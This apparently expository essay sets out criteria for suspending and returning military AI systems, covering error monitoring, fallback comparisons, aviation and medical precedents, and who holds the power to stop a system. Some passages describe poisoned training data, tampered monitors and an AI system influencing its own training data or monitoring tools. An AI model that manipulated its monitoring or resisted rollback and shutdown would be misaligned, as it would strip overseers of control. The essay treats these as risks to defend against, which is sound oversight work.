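*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes another approach, which doesn't need the true answers. It estimates which outputs are probably wrong and raises an alarm if their share increases. It keeps false alarms under control as long as the estimator doesn't start flagging many more correct outputs in the new conditions. It can also miss real errors, because a decoy that fools the classifier may also fool the estimator. An alarm is a good reason to check more outputs, but the absence of one is weak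 evidence that the classifier is still reliable.

### Misleading scores and worse decisions

Confidence scores can become misleading even if the classifier's error rate has not changed. If labels given a 90 percent score are right 90 percent of the time, the chance that 82 or fewer of 100 checked labels are right is about 1 percent. But testers who check five score levels every month make 60 comparisons a year, and have about a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Checking another 100 labels would usually show whether an alarm was false.

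The response to a faulty score depends on what the score controls. If an analyst only reads it, the force can hide the percentages while engineers correct them, and keep using the labels. If an autonomous weapon attacks anything above a set score, the force should suspend the weapon, because the same fault changes what it attacks.

A system can also meet its specification while the people who use it get worse at their jobs. An analyst who once searched the whole image may start looking only inside the boxes the classifier draws. To detect such a decline, a force has to compare analysts' accuracy on similar cases with and without the system. Detecting a fall from 85 to 80 percent correct takes about 900 cases each way, for example 30 analysts who each judge 30 images with the system and 30 without it. Cases judged by the same analyst are not fully independent, so the number needed could be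 higher.

Organisers should separately count mistakes that endanger civilians, and record whether people used the system. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that operators bypass systems they don't trust, and a tool that analysts ignore will look harmless in the comparison.

### Events that need no count

For the remaining criteria, waiting for statistics would be a mistake. If testers have never measured a classifier in snow, even its first use there is risky. The British military's aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends that early machine-learning models in aircraft systems stay fixed and operate within defined conditions. A force can restrict the system to those conditions before anything goes wrong. To prevent needless stoppages, testers should state tolerances, such as altitudes between 300 and 1,500 metres, instead of listing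 only the exact conditions they tested.

This is harder for AI agents, which can choose their own sources and software tools during a task. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims about a bounded mission, but not broad claims about how the whole system behaves. So for a planning agent, the tested conditions should include the databases it may consult and the tools it may use.

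An unexplained serious failure might be a classifier labelling a marked ambulance as a launcher in clear daylight. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk AI, lists material incidents among its grounds for suspending or revoking permission, along with inaccurate evidence, changes beyond the approved scope and new policy thresholds. Nobody may ever be able to fully explain why an opaque system failed, so investigators could treat a failure as explained once they can reproduce it and state the conditions in which it would happen again.

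They need good records to do that. Lugo and Davis warn that a programme might not be able to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software exploit, poisoned data or a compromised model, because the rules don't clearly require records that link each release to its data and model weights. Richard and colleagues describe tools that record everything an agent received and replay the run. A successful replay reproduces the recorded set-up, but not necessarily the whole deployed system.

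This criterion could easily cause too many suspensions, because a classifier with an approved error rate of 2 percent will get one label in 50 wrong without any new fault. A wrong label in fog should count toward the running score if the test record already lists fog as a weakness. Mislabeling the ambulance in daylight is a new kind of error, so every unit with the same model should stop using it to nominate targets until investigators know more.

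The clearest case for withdrawing a system is when people can no longer stop it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) would require people to restore the ability to roll back and shut down the system before it continues any safety-relevant action. For decision-support systems, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) adds that authorised staff must be able to reject an output without breaking the workflow. An officer who can reject a target only by halting the whole strike list has little practical ability to reject it.

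Short radio dropouts will cause false alarms. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 200 metres during a ten-second dropout, so the longest acceptable dropout depends on how close civilians are. An enemy who learns the limit can jam the link to ground the drones. It is probably safest for each drone to stop attacking when it loses contact, while the rest of the fleet keeps flying.

Engineers can sometimes check suspected tampering quickly by comparing a digital fingerprint of the fielded model with that of the approved copy, and a clerical mistake should come to light within hours. A match doesn't rule out poisoned training data, because the data may have been poisoned before approval. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* considers a related danger, an AI system that has influenced its own training data or monitoring tools, and proposes quarantining the affected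 material and discarding every safety assessment that relied on it. The same precaution makes sense after an enemy attack, since a tampered monitor could falsely show that the system is working normally.

On untested updates, Lugo and Davis fear that managers will treat a material change to a model as an ordinary software release. The TAID Working Group would send every changed component of a deployed system back to integration testing or an earlier stage. American practice is moving faster. Kane and Chaudhry report that a January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires adopting leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

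A system should not be withdrawn for every minor software change, such as a correction to a menu. Richard and colleagues point to change-control plans, in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a limited range of modifications to a medical device in advance. Urgent security patches are harder to handle, because going back to the old version restores the vulnerability. A force might install the patch at once and restrict the system to low-risk uses until testers have finished checking it.

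An agent that retains memories from earlier tasks is no longer quite the system that testers examined, even if nobody has changed its software. Richard and colleagues describe a possible safeguard, which is to keep a frozen copy of the approved version, give it a sample of the live inputs that the deployed agent receives, and measure how far the two have diverged.

### Is the fallback any better?

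A failing system may still be better than whatever replaces it. NIST's *Manage* advises organisations to weigh an AI system's risks against its benefits and to consider alternatives that don't use AI. For a weapon or targeting tool, that means estimating the harm with the system and without it, including harm done by enemy forces that nobody stops.

Suppose a classifier's error rate has risen to 5 percent. Analysts working without it make fewer mistakes but find fewer targets. Each wrong strike kills four civilians on average.

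| Per month | Keep the classifier | Analysts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong strikes | 5 | 1.2 |
| Civilians killed in wrong strikes | 20 | 4.8 |
| Correct strikes | 95 | 38.8 |

Suspending the classifier would spare about 15 civilians a month and leave about 56 more enemy vehicles in action. This would save lives overall unless those vehicles went on to kill more than 0.27 people each on average. A rocket launcher might well kill more than that, but a supply lorry probably would not, so the same error rate could justify different decisions for different targets. But an attack that fails to distinguish civilians from combatants is unlawful however many soldiers it might save.

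In air defence, suspending a system can cause far more deaths than it prevents. For example, an automatic gun might protect a base from 50 attack drones a month, missing 4 percent of them, while a crew aiming by hand would miss 20 percent. If each drone that gets through kills 1.5 people on average, 3 people would die each month with the automatic gun and 15 with manual aiming. Engineers might then discover a fault that will make the gun shoot down a friendly helicopter with four people aboard about once every ten months, an average of 0.4 deaths a month. Switching the gun off would prevent those deaths but cause 12 more each month from drone attacks.

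Restricting the gun is better than withdrawing it. Helicopters could use a corridor that the gun can't fire into, or the crew could authorise each shot while friendly aircraft are nearby. The Air Force's 2003 order on the Patriot was much broader, and it did little harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles.

These comparisons depend on knowing how well the fallback works, and forces may stop measuring that once the AI is in use. The fallback can also have the same fault if it runs on the same underlying model. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, which should make replacements easier to find. But a replacement untested for the task raises the same doubts as an untested update.

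Loss of manual skills can also distort the comparison. If a year without practice raised the analysts' error rate from 3 to 6 percent, they would make more mistakes per strike than the failing classifier. The classifier would then seem worth keeping even though it had not improved, and the force would find it increasingly hard to withdraw. The Patriot crews of 2003 had also lost some of their skills.

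Tradewind AI lists deskilling among the things to monitor after deployment. To limit it, analysts could work one shift in ten without the classifier. At 50 checked cases per shift, 18 of these shifts would also provide the 900 unaided cases needed to see whether the system helps. This would slow the unit's work, but otherwise analysts may be unable to work unaided if the system is withdrawn.

### What aviation and medicine do

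Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. After the first crash, the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), kept the aircraft in service and told pilots how to respond. In effect, it relied on them to manage a system that many barely knew. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA did so two days after China.

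Neither regulator waited for a full explanation. Accident investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia led the inquiries, separately from the FAA, which had approved the aircraft. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned the software. It also required new pilot training and work on each aircraft before it carried passengers again.

In December 2023 the US military grounded its V-22 Ospreys, a week after one crashed off Japan and killed eight airmen. Flights resumed in March 2024, at first only within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield. A force can use a limit like this when it understands part of a fault and urgently needs the equipment.

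Medical device recalls provide a model for the supplier's role. Manufacturers start most American recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one when there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. A recall may mean correcting a device without removing it. In 2007, Medtronic stopped selling a defibrillator lead that was prone to fracture, but advised against routinely removing leads from patients because the operation was dangerous. A force could likewise stop issuing a doubtful system to new units while each unit that already uses it compares it with its fallback.

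In medicine, monitoring continues after approval. The Sentinel Initiative's *Mini Sentinel Methods Sequential Testing Report* explains that trials before approval are generally too small to detect rare harms systematically and don't always include people like those who will use the product. Military tests have the same limits, since even 300 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate just below 1 percent.

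The comparison is limited because people may die the same night an air-defence system is withdrawn, whereas grounding an airliner mainly costs money. Civilian regulators also announce their decisions, and *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes publishing every revocation. An armed force has to warn all its units and allies without revealing to the enemy which camouflage defeats its classifier.

### Who should be able to stop it

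Operators see a failure first, so they should be able to disengage a system at once without asking permission. But one operator's experience is a poor basis for withdrawing it everywhere. Suppose each of 500 operators finds out whether 20 outputs were correct in a shift. Even at the accepted error rate of 2 percent, about 30 of them (6 percent) will see two or more errors, and could reasonably think something is wrong when nothing has changed. Someone has to combine reports from all the operators to distinguish bad luck from a fault.

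Commanders know the drawbacks of the fallback and can change the mission to suit it, so they should be able to suspend a system in their own units. They are less well placed to decide that a suspect system is safe, because superiors may judge them by the number of targets they strike, and they may have asked for the system themselves.

A test authority should have the power to suspend a model across the force and to approve its return, because it can combine results from every unit and has less to gain from the next strike. But it is far from operations and slow to act, so withdrawal should be automatic once a criterion is met, while the authority investigates. Richard and colleagues note that someone outside the test organisation typically decides whether to field a system. Unless that changes, testers may find a fault and have no power to act on it.

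The United States has not clearly assigned this job. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 for making assurance a main aim without naming an office to provide it. They also describe a Pentagon board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Suspension rules that exist only as department policy might be waived in the same way.

In some emergencies, a commander will need a suspended system. *R-BED* would allow exceptions to its rules if someone records the reason, the approver and an expiry date. For a targeting system, a senior commander outside the unit could approve a 48-hour exception after comparing the expected harm from using the system with that from using the fallback. The short limit would prevent the exception from becoming normal practice.

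Suppliers may be the first to learn of a fault, but they profit from continued use and don't know how much harm stopping would do in battle. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence when supplier guardrails meet operational reality* describes a hypothetical supplier that insists on a contractual right to suspend its service if the customer breaches limits on use. The supplier could use that right to enforce its terms, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude, but not to suspend a system because its error rate was rising.

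The contract could require the supplier to report serious faults within 24 hours and penalize it for failing to do so. This would use the supplier's knowledge without giving it control of an operation. Goussac and Boulanin also want states to keep the ability to test suppliers' claims independently. States would need this when a supplier says it has fixed a fault.

### Conditions for return

*R-BED* requires an independent retest after a deficiency is fixed. For a classifier that failed in snow, the retest should use snow images that engineers did not see while making the repair, as well as desert images. The TAID Working Group describes shadow running, in which a new model processes live data alongside the current one without affecting decisions. A suspended classifier could run the same way alongside the analysts who have replaced it.

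The force must also deal with what the system produced before it was suspended, because suspension does not correct earlier errors. A classifier that was tampered with may have put dozens of targets on a list that commanders are still using. Analysts should recheck every pending target that depended on its labels, starting with those due to be struck soonest.

The force should tell operators what changed and watch the repaired system more closely. For the first weeks after a return, the running score could start at 1.445, halfway to the suspension limit. Two errors in the first 14 checked outputs would then suspend the classifier again. This would raise the risk of stopping a sound system in the first round from 5 percent to about 23, so the setting suits a targeting tool better than the gun that protects a base.

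If investigators never find the cause, the force may still be able to exclude the conditions in which the failure happened, as the military did when it limited how far the Osprey could fly from an airfield. This works for a classifier that fails only in snow, but not in the daylight ambulance case, where nobody knows which conditions to exclude. A suspension in such a case should have an end date, perhaps six months away, after which the force withdraws the system from target nomination unless the test authority has approved its return.
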